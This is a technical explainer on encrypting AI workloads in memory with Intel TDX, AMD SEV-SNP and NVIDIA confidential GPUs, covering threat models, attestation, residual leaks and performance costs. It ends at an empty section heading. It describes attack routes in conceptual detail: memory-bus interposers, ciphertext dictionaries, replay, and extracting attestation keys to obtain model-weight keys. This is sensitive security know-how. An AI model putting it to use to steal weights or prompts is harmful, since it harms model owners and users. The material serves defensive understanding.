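# Encrypting AI workloads in memory: protection against a compromised hypervisor or physical insider, and its limits

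## What encrypting data in use means, and who it is meant to keep out

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep a program's data encrypted in a server's memory while the program runs. It lets people run sensitive work on machines that someone else owns and operates, with less need to trust the operator. Intel and AMD build it into their server processors, and NVIDIA has extended it to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run large AI models. For an AI service, the secrets are users' prompts, the model's answers, and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that someone would copy to get the model.

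### How an ordinary server exposes a guest's memory

Cloud providers usually divide a physical server among several customers. Software called the hypervisor does this by running a number of virtual machines, or guests, each with its own operating system. Every guest numbers its memory from zero, in pages of 4,096 bytes, and the hypervisor keeps a table that translates those page numbers into places in the server's real memory. If a chatbot running in a guest stores a user's prompt in guest page 2, and the table maps that page to real page 7, the hypervisor can read the prompt from real page 7 much as it would read its own memory, and the guest gets no sign of it.

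By design, an ordinary guest has to trust its hypervisor, which has full access to the guest's memory and the rest of its state, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel's help. An employee with administrator rights on the host therefore has that access too, and so does an intruder who takes over the hypervisor.

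Someone with physical access to the server has other ways to attack it. In a cold boot attack, the attacker reads the memory chips before their contents fade. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes this as harvesting a single snapshot from a locked machine. An attacker can also fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and monitors or disturbs the traffic while the server runs. Similar instruments exist for PCIe, the connection between the processor and devices such as GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, point out that hardware engineers routinely use them for debugging. They also point to the baseboard management controller, a second small computer on most server motherboards with its own network connection. A technician who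 logs in to it gets a virtual screen and keyboard, control of the power, and the means to replace firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Disk encryption protects data at rest, and protocols such as HTTPS protect data in transit across a network. Neither of these older kinds of encryption protects data while a program is using it. An ordinary processor cannot do useful arithmetic on ciphertext, so the program has to decrypt the data into memory first. Even if a company encrypts its model weights on every disk, the weights remain in plaintext in memory for as long as the model is answering requests.

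Data-in-use encryption covers only that gap. In the white paper that introduced its current technology, AMD (2020) tells customers to add full-disk encryption, because the memory protection does not cover stored data. It also tells them to encrypt whatever they send out, because network and storage traffic passes through pages that the guest deliberately shares with the host and that the guest's own key does not protect.

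### Inside a confidential virtual machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose code and data the rest of the machine should not be able to read or change. In Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the TEE holds a chosen part of one application and is called an enclave. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole guest, including its operating system. Intel supports CVMs with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD supports them with SEV-SNP, the third generation of a line that began in 2016. For the first two generations, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might contain bugs but that its operators acted in good faith. For SEV-SNP, AMD assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may work with devices and other guests to attack a guest.

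When a CVM starts, the hardware generates a random encryption key for it. The key stays in the memory controller, the part of the processor that handles traffic to the memory modules, where software cannot read it. Every memory request carries a tag that identifies the guest, and the controller uses the tag to select the key. AMD's controllers have one key slot per guest, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes a slightly different scheme in which the key's number occupies spare upper bits of the memory address, and the hardware reserves a range of those numbers for confidential guests so that the hypervisor cannot use them.

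When the chatbot in the CVM writes the same prompt as before, the text first goes into the processor's caches, small fast memories on the chip, where it stays in plaintext. When the processor needs cache space, it sends the text to main memory in 64-byte units called cache lines, and an encryption engine on that path encrypts each line. The engine decrypts the line when the program asks for it again. The guest software therefore always computes on plaintext, and only ciphertext leaves the chip. The registers, which hold the values the processor is currently working on, also contain plaintext, so the hardware encrypts their contents each time control passes from the guest to the hypervisor.

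If the hypervisor now reads real page 7, it gets ciphertext in AMD's 2020 design. AMD saw no need to block the read, since the encryption already hides the contents. Intel marks every cache line with an ownership bit that records whether a confidential guest wrote it. If one did, a hypervisor that reads the line gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues explain in *TDXRay* that Intel does this because ciphertext can itself leak information to someone who can collect and compare it. An interposer on the memory wires still picks up the ciphertext, because the check takes place inside the processor.

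Encryption alone also doesn't stop the hypervisor from tampering with a guest's memory. Because the hypervisor still allocates memory, it can point a guest's page at different memory, restore old contents, or silently corrupt what is there, according to AMD's slides for hypervisor developers (2022). To prevent this, SEV-SNP requires that if a guest can read a private page at all, it must read the value it last wrote there.

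AMD enforces the rule with the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for every page of real memory that guests may use. Each entry records who owns the page and, if a guest owns it, which guest page number it belongs to. The processor checks the table before any write, whoever makes it, and before a guest's reads of its private pages. If the hypervisor tries to write to real page 7, it triggers a fault. The hypervisor could instead leave page 7 alone, assign real page 9 to the same guest page 2, and alter its own translation table to match. This fails because each new entry starts out marked as not validated, and only the guest can change the mark. When the guest next accesses page 2, the processor raises an exception. The guest's operating system has already validated page 2 once, so it can conclude that it is under attack and shut down. The defence therefore depends on the customer's own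 software, because it works only if the guest's operating system never validates the same page number twice.

In Intel TDX, the hypervisor does not control the table that maps a guest's private pages to physical memory. This table, called the Secure Extended Page Tables, is managed by the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected mode of the processor. The hypervisor can request that the module map or remove a page, but it cannot edit the entries. It can still overwrite a guest's memory, because Intel's hardware does not check ownership when software writes a full cache line. But the write clears the ownership bit, so the guest's next read of that memory produces an error, which may crash the guest but should prevent it from using the altered data.

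All this shifts trust more than it removes it. The TDX module is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work as claimed for the protection to hold. Version 1.5 of the module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0. Swidowski and colleagues found one vulnerability in that code that could let a hypervisor fully compromise a guest, and four more that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five. Customers can check the module's version before relying on it, using a method described below.

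### Why equal values give equal ciphertexts

Both companies encrypt memory with AES, the standard cipher, which turns a block of 16 bytes into another block of 16 bytes under a secret key. Used bare, AES would turn every block of zeros in a guest's memory into the same ciphertext, and anyone looking at the memory could see where the zeros were. The mode called AES-XTS prevents this by mixing the location into each block:

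C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, and E_K1 is AES under the key K1. ⊕ is exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. To compute T, the "tweak", the hardware encrypts the physical address under a second key, K2, and adjusts the result so that each of the four blocks in a cache line has its own T. Zeros at two different addresses therefore encrypt to different ciphertexts.

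But nothing in the formula changes with time. Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again to one address. The keys are the same and so is T. With invented ciphertexts, cut short, the memory holds:

| Write | Plaintext P | Calculation | Ciphertext C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | E_K1(0 ⊕ T) ⊕ T | 7c41… |
| Second | 1 | E_K1(1 ⊕ T) ⊕ T | e09b… |
| Third | 0 | E_K1(0 ⊕ T) ⊕ T | 7c41… |

Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. An observer without the key can see that the value changed and then changed back. If the observer also learns that the first write was a 0, they know that 7c41… means 0 at that address until the key changes. By repeating this for other values, they can build a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext. This works well for a block that can take only a few values, because the dictionary needs only a few entries, but poorly for a block of random bytes, which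 will hardly ever repeat.

Intel states that AES-XTS gives confidentiality only against someone who sees the ciphertext once, as in a cold boot attack, and not against someone who watches while the data changes. Software can defend itself by mixing a fresh random value into a block at every write, which takes extra memory. Reusing the same random value only enlarges the dictionary an attacker must build. Longer keys do not help either. AMD moved from 128-bit keys in its Milan server chips to 256-bit keys in the next generation, Genoa, but the tweak remained deterministic, as *AMD SEV-SNP* notes. The 2025 TEE.fail attack exploits this determinism with a tap on the memory wires.

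### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Hiding the contents of memory is one of several guarantees, and it is easy to assume the others hold when they don't. Suppose a guest stores a flag in a 16-byte block of its own. The flag is 1 if a certain user may download the model weights and 0 if not. An administrator has just withdrawn the permission, changing the flag from 1 to 0.

Confidentiality means that an outsider cannot tell which value the memory holds. Integrity means that nobody has altered the value. Suppose the value is a flag, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An attacker who overwrites its ciphertext with junk cannot choose what the junk will decrypt to, but the result will almost certainly be nonzero, and a careless program may treat any nonzero value as yes. Freshness means that the memory holds the latest value, not an old copy. An attacker who recorded the ciphertext while the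 flag was 1 can put it back after the flag changes to 0, and it will decrypt to 1 without error.

The usual protection for integrity is an authentication tag, a short checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The processor stores the tag with the data and checks it on every read. Junk data written by an attacker fails the check, but an old ciphertext passes if the attacker also restores its old tag. To detect this kind of replay, the processor has to keep a record that changes with every write and that the attacker cannot restore to an earlier state.

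AMD's table and Intel's ownership bit protect integrity and freshness against a hypervisor without tags or counters, because a hypervisor can reach memory only through the processor, which performs the checks. Intel calls this logical integrity. It doesn't protect against a person who changes the memory or its signals from outside. Some Intel processors offer cryptographic integrity as an option for that case, with a tag of fewer than 30 bits on each cache line. The tag covers the ciphertext, the address and the ownership bit, but includes no counter. It takes up space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so operators who switch it on lose some reliability.

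According to Intel, the cryptographic and logical modes both protect confidentiality and integrity against software attacks, and both prevent replay by software. Intel says that against physical attacks, both modes protect confidentiality only partially and neither prevents replay. The cryptographic mode also partially protects integrity against physical attacks, while the logical mode does not protect it at all. DDRop, an attack that uses a device to discard memory writes, exploits the lack of replay protection.

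### The integrity tree that servers gave up

Intel once shipped processors that protected memory against replay. Gueron designed the memory encryption engine in the first SGX processors to provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness, on the assumption that nothing outside the processor package could be trusted. Each cache line had its own 56-bit counter, which increased with every write. The engine mixed the address and the counter into the encryption, so the three writes in the table above would have produced three unrelated ciphertexts. It also computed a 56-bit tag over each line and its counter.

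There were too many counters to keep on the chip, so they had to be stored in the same untrusted memory as the data, where an attacker could restore their old values too. Gueron's design therefore arranged them in a tree. Eight counters share a cache line, and that line has a tag that depends on a counter one level up. The counters at that level are grouped and protected in the same way, and so on up to a 4-kilobyte root that never leaves the processor. An attacker who restores an old line of data must also restore its old tag and counter, then the tag and counter at each level above, up to the root, which the attacker can't reach. At the first mismatch, the engine locked the memory controller, and the machine hung until someone restarted it with new keys. Gueron estimated that a successful forgery would take about two million years of automated attempts on one machine.

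The protection reduced usable memory and slowed programs down. Programs could use 96 megabytes of a 128-megabyte region; nearly all the rest held tags, counters and alignment gaps. The engine had to fetch six cache lines from memory to read and verify one, unless a small cache of recent counters let it skip the walk up the tree. The slowdown averaged 5.5% and ranged from 2.2% to 14% on a Go-playing benchmark chosen to isolate the engine's effect.

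Those figures suit a program that protects a few passwords, but a language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a thousand times what the engine could protect. Intel's engineers ran into the problem when they took SGX from personal computers to servers. The slides *Scaling Intel SGX* list the challenges, including the tree's effect on speed and the storage it takes up. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; dated 2021 by Intel) presents the server design as a response to cloud providers who wanted to offer SGX to their customers. That design uses AES-XTS and has no tree. According to draft Linux kernel documentation, which Dr. Greg (2020) quoted on the developers' mailing list, the new scheme "throws away the Merkle tree" and loses integrity and replay protection, but in return allows protected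 memory of variable size.

Because of that trade-off, a current server can hold an entire confidential guest in encrypted memory, but it protects that memory less well against someone with an interposer than Intel's desktop chips of a decade ago protected their 96 megabytes.

### Attestation and the release of keys

A remote customer cannot see any of these mechanisms, so the provider could run an ordinary guest and call it confidential. Attestation guards against this by having the hardware sign a report identifying the loaded software and the kind of chip. The customer checks the signatures before sending anything secret.

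When a guest launches on an AMD server, the hypervisor supplies its first pages unencrypted, so they must contain no secrets. A security processor inside the chip computes a digest of the pages' contents and layout. Once the guest is running, it creates a public-private key pair and requests a report from the security processor containing the launch digest, details of the platform, and a hash of the new public key. The security processor signs the report with the attestation key, which it derives from a secret fused into the chip and the version numbers of the trusted firmware. The derivation uses one-way functions so that an old firmware version cannot produce the key of a newer one.

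The customer checks the signatures in reverse order. A certificate from AMD confirms that the attestation key belongs to a genuine AMD chip with a given firmware version, and that key's signature authenticates the report. The customer then compares the digest in the report with the digest of the software they expected. If everything matches, the customer can encrypt a secret to the guest's public key, and only that guest can decrypt it. AMD says this process delays the decision about trust and leaves it to the guest's owner.

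TDX works the same way, with one extra step. The guest obtains a local report, and a special SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, signs it to produce a "quote" that outsiders can verify, so TDX attestation depends on SGX. When Intel fixes a flaw in a trusted component, it raises that component's version number and can then make machines without the fix show up in attestation as less secure. Someone still has to check the attestation, and Swidowski and colleagues stress that customers may delegate the checking to a service but remain responsible for the decision.

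In AI, attestation is used mainly to release keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the usual arrangement, in which a model provider ships its weights encrypted, with a policy that lists the approved software. A key service compares each attestation report with the policy and sends the decryption key only if they match. The company that runs the servers stores the weights but never holds the key. NVIDIA's GPUs also attest themselves, so the policy can cover the chip that runs the model.

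Anyone who extracts the attestation key can sign a report that passes verification for a machine with no protection, and the key service will send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The thief can do this without breaking into a guest's memory. Intel (2025) acknowledges that two interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, can reach the attestation keys of SGX.

### What the vendors claim and what they exclude

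A threat model states which attacks a product is supposed to resist. The vendors agree that theirs should include attacks by the hypervisor, which the technology was created to stop, and exclude denial of service. A host can always shut down a guest or refuse to start it, and providers would be unlikely to accept hardware that prevented this. Intel and AMD trust their own signed firmware but not the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

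Customers are largely responsible for defending against side channels, which leak information through how a computation behaves, such as its timing or the memory addresses it accesses. Hornetz and colleagues recovered users' prompts from memory access patterns on TDX. In its *TDXRay* bulletin, AMD classed such techniques as known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and advised developers to follow existing practices such as constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secret.

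The vendors' statements about physical attacks are harder to reconcile. AMD says its encryption can block cold boot attacks, but it excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine because they are very complex and need considerable local access and resources. After researchers carried out such an attack on DDR5, the current type of server memory, AMD maintained that position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also left these attacks out of scope. Yet Intel's original white paper on TDX had claimed some defence against active attacks on the memory interface, including modification and aliasing (making two addresses lead to the same memory), though it explicitly excluded replay. Given Intel's 2026 account, that claim can be only partly true, and only in the optional cryptographic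 mode.

NVIDIA's position is even less settled. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, and they include interposers on both memory and PCIe in their explanation. But the memory attached to the processor relies on Intel's or AMD's encryption, and both companies exclude interposers. Nertney and Mandakolathur also put "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope without saying how these differ from basic ones. NVIDIA's current documentation lists physical attacks, without qualification, among the things that confidential computing does not protect against. It seems safer to rely on the current documentation.

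Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, which in practice means asking who can reach the rack. In the table, "inside" means the vendor claims to protect a guest's secrets against the threat. In the last row, it means the vendor claims to protect the guest's ability to run.

| Threat | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
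| Hypervisor and host operating system | Inside | Inside | Inside, in combination with TDX or SEV-SNP |
| Firmware | BIOS inside; the customer must trust the TDX module, its loaders and the processor | BIOS inside; the customer must trust the security processor's firmware and the processor's updatable code | Unsigned and rolled-back GPU firmware inside; the customer must trust NVIDIA's signed firmware |
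| Side channels | Outside, though Intel has made some attacks harder | Outside, apart from an optional defence for branch prediction | Outside, though the GPU disables its performance counters |
| Physical attack | Cold boot inside; interposers on the memory bus outside | Cold boot inside; attacks on the memory bus of a running machine outside | "Basic" attacks inside in the 2025 white paper; all physical attack outside in the current documentation |
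| Denial of service by the host | Outside | Outside | Outside |

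## Where prompts and model weights sit in an NVIDIA confidential GPU server

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects data up to the edge of the processor chip. Large language models run mainly on GPUs, which have their own memory and wiring, so a prompt has to leave the processor before the model can work on it. GPU confidential computing protects the prompt beyond that point. NVIDIA introduced the feature with its Hopper chips (H100 and H200) and kept it in the newer Blackwell chips (B200 and B300). The feature requires a CVM running under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

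An AI server often holds eight GPUs. PCIe connects each of them to the processor, and NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster connection, links the GPUs to one another so that they can share a model too big for one. Each GPU's main memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips inside the same sealed package as the GPU. The table shows a prompt's route through this hardware. The weights take the same route once, when the service starts, and then stay in GPU memory.

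| Place | State of the data | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM's private memory | Plaintext to the guest's software, ciphertext in the memory modules | The processor's encryption and access checks |
| Staging buffer shared with the GPU | Encrypted | Encryption only; the host can read and overwrite the ciphertext |
| PCIe | Encrypted | Encryption only |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Plaintext on Hopper, and very probably on the B200 and B300 | Access control, and the difficulty of opening the package |
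| The GPU's computing cores | Plaintext | Access control |
| NVLink | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | Access control on Hopper, encryption on Blackwell |

### From the network to the staging buffer

When a user sends a prompt to a chatbot on such a server, HTTPS protects it on the network. If the connection ends inside the guest, the host can access only ciphertext. The guest's software decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes.

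The weights arrive as an encrypted file, and the guest has to pass attestation to get the key. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, an agent inside the guest collects the evidence from both the processor and the GPU, and the key service can pass the GPU's part to NVIDIA for checking. The guest then decrypts the weights in its private memory. (The GPU's report does not tie it to a particular server, which matters for relay attacks.)

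The processor blocks all devices, including the GPU, from reading that private memory. The guest therefore encrypts the tokens or weights again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and copies them to what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that the guest shares with the host. The GPU reads the ciphertext over PCIe and decrypts it into its own memory. The model's answer comes back the same way, usually one token at a time.

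The GPU driver in the guest and a small control processor on the GPU agree on keys through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions with them. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot learn from reading their messages. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens next on an H100. The study, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026 and is the most detailed outside examination of the system covered here.

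They found that the driver derives 44 session keys from the shared secret. Thirty-two are for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has one pair of keys for ordinary programs and another for the operating system, with one key in each pair for each direction. Six more protect commands, small transfers and error reports exchanged with the control processor. The last six protect messages to SEC2, a security processor on the GPU.

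This route is encrypted with AES-GCM. Unlike the AES-XTS used for main memory, it uses a new initialization vector for every message, so an eavesdropper sees different ciphertext even when the key and plaintext stay the same. Each message also carries an authentication tag, which lets the receiver reject altered data. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver uses its own message count to decrypt, so a replayed message fails too.

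Traffic to the GPU therefore has confidentiality, integrity and freshness, even against someone with a probe on the PCIe wires. The CVM's private memory holds the same prompt and the guest's copies of the session keys, but it lacks freshness against a physical attacker. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

### The protected region and the register firewall

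Data arriving at the GPU goes into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once a computing core has used this region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside. Without that rule, a program could copy a decrypted prompt to a place the host can read. Copy engines can move data across the boundary, but they encrypt data leaving the region and decrypt and check data entering it. The GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before that memory becomes visible to the host again.

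On an ordinary server, an administrator can access a GPU's memory and control registers (small storage locations that configure the chip) through its base address registers (BARs), which map both into the processor's address space. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks this access to the protected region of memory and to most of the control registers. Some registers stay accessible because the host still has to manage the card. NVIDIA does not publish a full description of the registers, so outsiders cannot look up which ones these are.

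Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A nonzero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides many registers and returns zero for each, so an attacker can't tell a protected register from an empty address. But 1,042 fields still return values, and most of their functions are unknown. One exposed value is a pointer that changes whenever the GPU logs a memory fault, such as a program reading an invalid address. Faults are rare, so Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low. They ask NVIDIA to explain what the other fields do and why the host needs them. Their scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show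 which ones a host could write to.

### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers to check whether the guest encrypts everything it puts in shared memory, and separated the traffic into six kinds. The clearest leak was in the commands the driver sends to the GPU's control processor. The driver encrypts the body of each command but leaves the header in plaintext, along with the pointers that mark which command comes next.

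A host that reads these headers can track the progress of commands. When a command fills several slots in the queue, the host can often infer its type from the number of slots. The host can also alter the pointers, which might let it reorder, repeat or skip commands, though it cannot forge the encrypted contents. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

Timing also reveals a little about the size of memory transfers. Researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the control processor over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host watching the command channel could tell large transfers from small ones. These were the driver's own transfers, which use a different route from users' data.

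The commands that wipe freed GPU memory are signed but not encrypted, so a host can see when wiping happens. The signal that reports the end of a wipe is unprotected, so a host could tamper with it. SEC2, which does the wiping, can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt its replies. Gu and colleagues could not determine why NVIDIA built it that way.

Gu and colleagues did not recover a prompt or any weights through these leaks, and it isn't obvious that anyone could. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, is a larger uncertainty because prompts and weights travel through it and its main components are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' keys and use OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, and they inferred that it encrypts bulk data. But they recorded both its confidentiality and its integrity as unknown.

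A later measurement fills part of this gap. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the guest while logging calls to OpenSSL's decryption routine. The 17,505 calls covered 8.44 gibibytes, enough to account for all the data. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk transfers from the GPU to the guest, but it doesn't show how CUDA protects the small structures that start each computation, such as the arguments passed to a GPU program.

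Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They used a single H100 with driver versions 550 and 570, so later drivers may behave differently.

### Is GPU memory encrypted?

NVIDIA leaves the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on Hopper GPUs unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package safe from common physical tools such as interposers. Descriptions of Blackwell conflict. Verma and Drean (2026), who work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models on confidential servers, write in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that HBM stays unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write the same about both generations in *CloakLM*. In their account, the hardware controls who may read the weights, but the memory cells hold them in plaintext.

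By contrast, Asad and Grunseid write that prompts and weights remain encrypted "in GPU memory". NVIDIA has referred to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell, and Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories".

Both of NVIDIA's phrases apply to Hopper as well as Blackwell. Hopper's HBM is not encrypted, so the phrases cannot be literal descriptions of HBM and are weak evidence that Blackwell's HBM is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid did not examine security, but they list PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink as the links that confidential mode encrypts, and do not mention HBM. HBM on the B200 and B300 is therefore probably unencrypted, although NVIDIA never says so outright in its white paper.

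How much this matters depends on how hard it is to reach the memory. An ordinary memory module plugs into a socket, so someone can insert an interposer between them. HBM's wires run inside the GPU package, densely packed under protective layers, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe them without breaking the chip. Gu and colleagues consider this technically challenging and very likely to destroy the GPU, and they exclude it from their threat model. If a model is spread over eight GPUs, the attack would have to succeed on all eight to get all the weights.

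A flaw in the access control would be a more practical danger. If a bug in NVIDIA's firmware let the host read the protected region, the host would get the model weights in plaintext, along with the KV cache, the intermediate values that a model stores for each earlier token in a conversation. A similar bug on the CPU side might expose only ciphertext.

Jain and colleagues propose a partial software remedy that scatters and shuffles the weights in HBM, so that a raw copy of the memory is hard to reassemble into a model. They describe the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the method fails against anyone who can read the map of where the pieces are stored.

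### Traffic between GPUs

When several GPUs share a model, they exchange partial results over NVLink many times for every token. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink as encrypted on both generations, but NVIDIA's documents, including one by Nertney and Mandakolathur, show that it is not encrypted on Hopper. Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches to one CVM and encrypts only the traffic to and from the processor. NVIDIA dropped NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. Other guests cannot access the group, but someone who could tap the links or the switches might read or alter the traffic between the GPUs.

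Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but the feature became available later than the chips. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink was missing from a confidential guest with eight GPUs and was told that an upcoming release would support it. The user later confirmed that it worked on eight B200s with driver version 590. Customers who want encrypted links therefore have to check the driver version as well as the type of GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain for the next generation, Vera Rubin, that covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

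### Why the arithmetic needs plaintext

Even if data were encrypted along the whole route, it would be exposed at the end, because a GPU, like a processor, cannot calculate with ordinary ciphertext. A cipher such as AES is designed to remove any relation between the original numbers and the ciphertext. Designers can only choose where to decrypt. Intel and AMD decrypt at the edge of the processor chip, while NVIDIA decrypts data as it enters GPU memory. Decrypting later, between the memory and the cores, would add a decryption step to every read, and the GPU reads a model's weights again on every pass. Jain and colleagues expect the overhead to be prohibitive.

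Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. For example, the server can combine the ciphertexts of 2 and 3 into a ciphertext that decrypts to 5, without having any of the three numbers in plaintext. In principle, a server could run a whole language model this way without exposing the prompt or the answer, so a user would not have to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to keep the prompt secret.

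Homomorphic encryption can multiply both running time and data size by up to 10,000, according to Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) in *Confidential LLM Inference*. At that upper limit, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take more than a day. Even simple image-recognition models take minutes to produce a result. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't assure the user that the server ran the right computation. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that trusted execution environments are currently the only practical way to protect language models in use.

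### What the protection costs

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations, because they run on plaintext, but it does slow communication. A model generates an answer one token per step for each conversation, and in every step the processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on.

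They checked what this does to a real model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, running in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. vLLM issued about 185 commands per step, so the expected delay was:

185 commands × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step

The measured step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Encryption used about half a percent of the processor's time. Nearly all the loss came from the number of commands, which software can reduce by recording a fixed sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, recording the entire step cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

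Another avoidable delay occurs at the end of each step, when the GPU returns the new token. Normally the serving program starts this copy and prepares the next step while it runs. In confidential mode, the program may have to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Newer software runs the copy in a separate thread so the main program can continue.

These two effects explain most of the spread in published results. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), NVIDIA tested software with such fixes. The table gives that test and others, each comparing the same workload with protection on and off. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and LoRA is a form of it that uses fewer computing resources by updating only a small set of added weights.

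| Model and workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, inference | H100 (Hopper) | 4–8% lower throughput | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning | Eight H200s (Hopper) | 18% lower throughput; 32% with LoRA | Verma and Drean |
| Qwen3-8B, inference, unmodified software | One B200 (Blackwell) | 34–39% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, inference, patched software | One B200 | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
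| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), inference, answers of 2,048 tokens | Eight B200s | About 3% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, inference, answers of 256 tokens | Eight B200s | 14% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B, inference, patched software | HGX B300 server (Blackwell) | 1–7.5% lower throughput | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning | Eight B300s | 21% lower throughput; 30% with LoRA | Verma and Drean |
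| A 41B model, training | Eight B200s | Steps take 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which fairly describes its better results but not its worst, a 7.5% loss with 128 simultaneous requests. Verma and Drean report the worst inference figures. With unmodified vLLM on Blackwell, the wait between tokens grew by about 30% on a busy server and more than doubled on a quiet one, which had little other work to hide the delay. With NVIDIA's own tuned serving software, the wait grew by as little as 1%. A company that tries confidential mode with standard software could easily overestimate how much the mode has to slow inference.

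In these tests, confidential mode slows training more than well-tuned inference. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training slowdown to NVLink encryption, since GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly. But Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, where NVLink carries plaintext. This casts some doubt on Asad and Grunseid's explanation, because much of the delay must come from something other than link encryption. Verma and Drean suspect the GPU's closed firmware but could not confirm it.

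Loading a model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large encrypted transfers from the processor to one GPU. At that speed, 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 14 seconds to load, compared with about 3 seconds at the normal 51.6 gigabytes per second. This delay occurs only when a service starts, provided the weights then stay in GPU memory.

The staging buffer causes much of the delay between processor and GPU, and the hardware companies plan to remove it. Under a standard called TDISP, a guest can let a GPU read its private memory directly after checking the GPU's identity, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Blackwell GPUs support this in principle, but the processor, firmware and drivers must also support it. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both GPU generations, and that Linux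 gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid still found no working support on their Blackwell server.

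## Fabricked: a hypervisor that switches off AMD's memory protection

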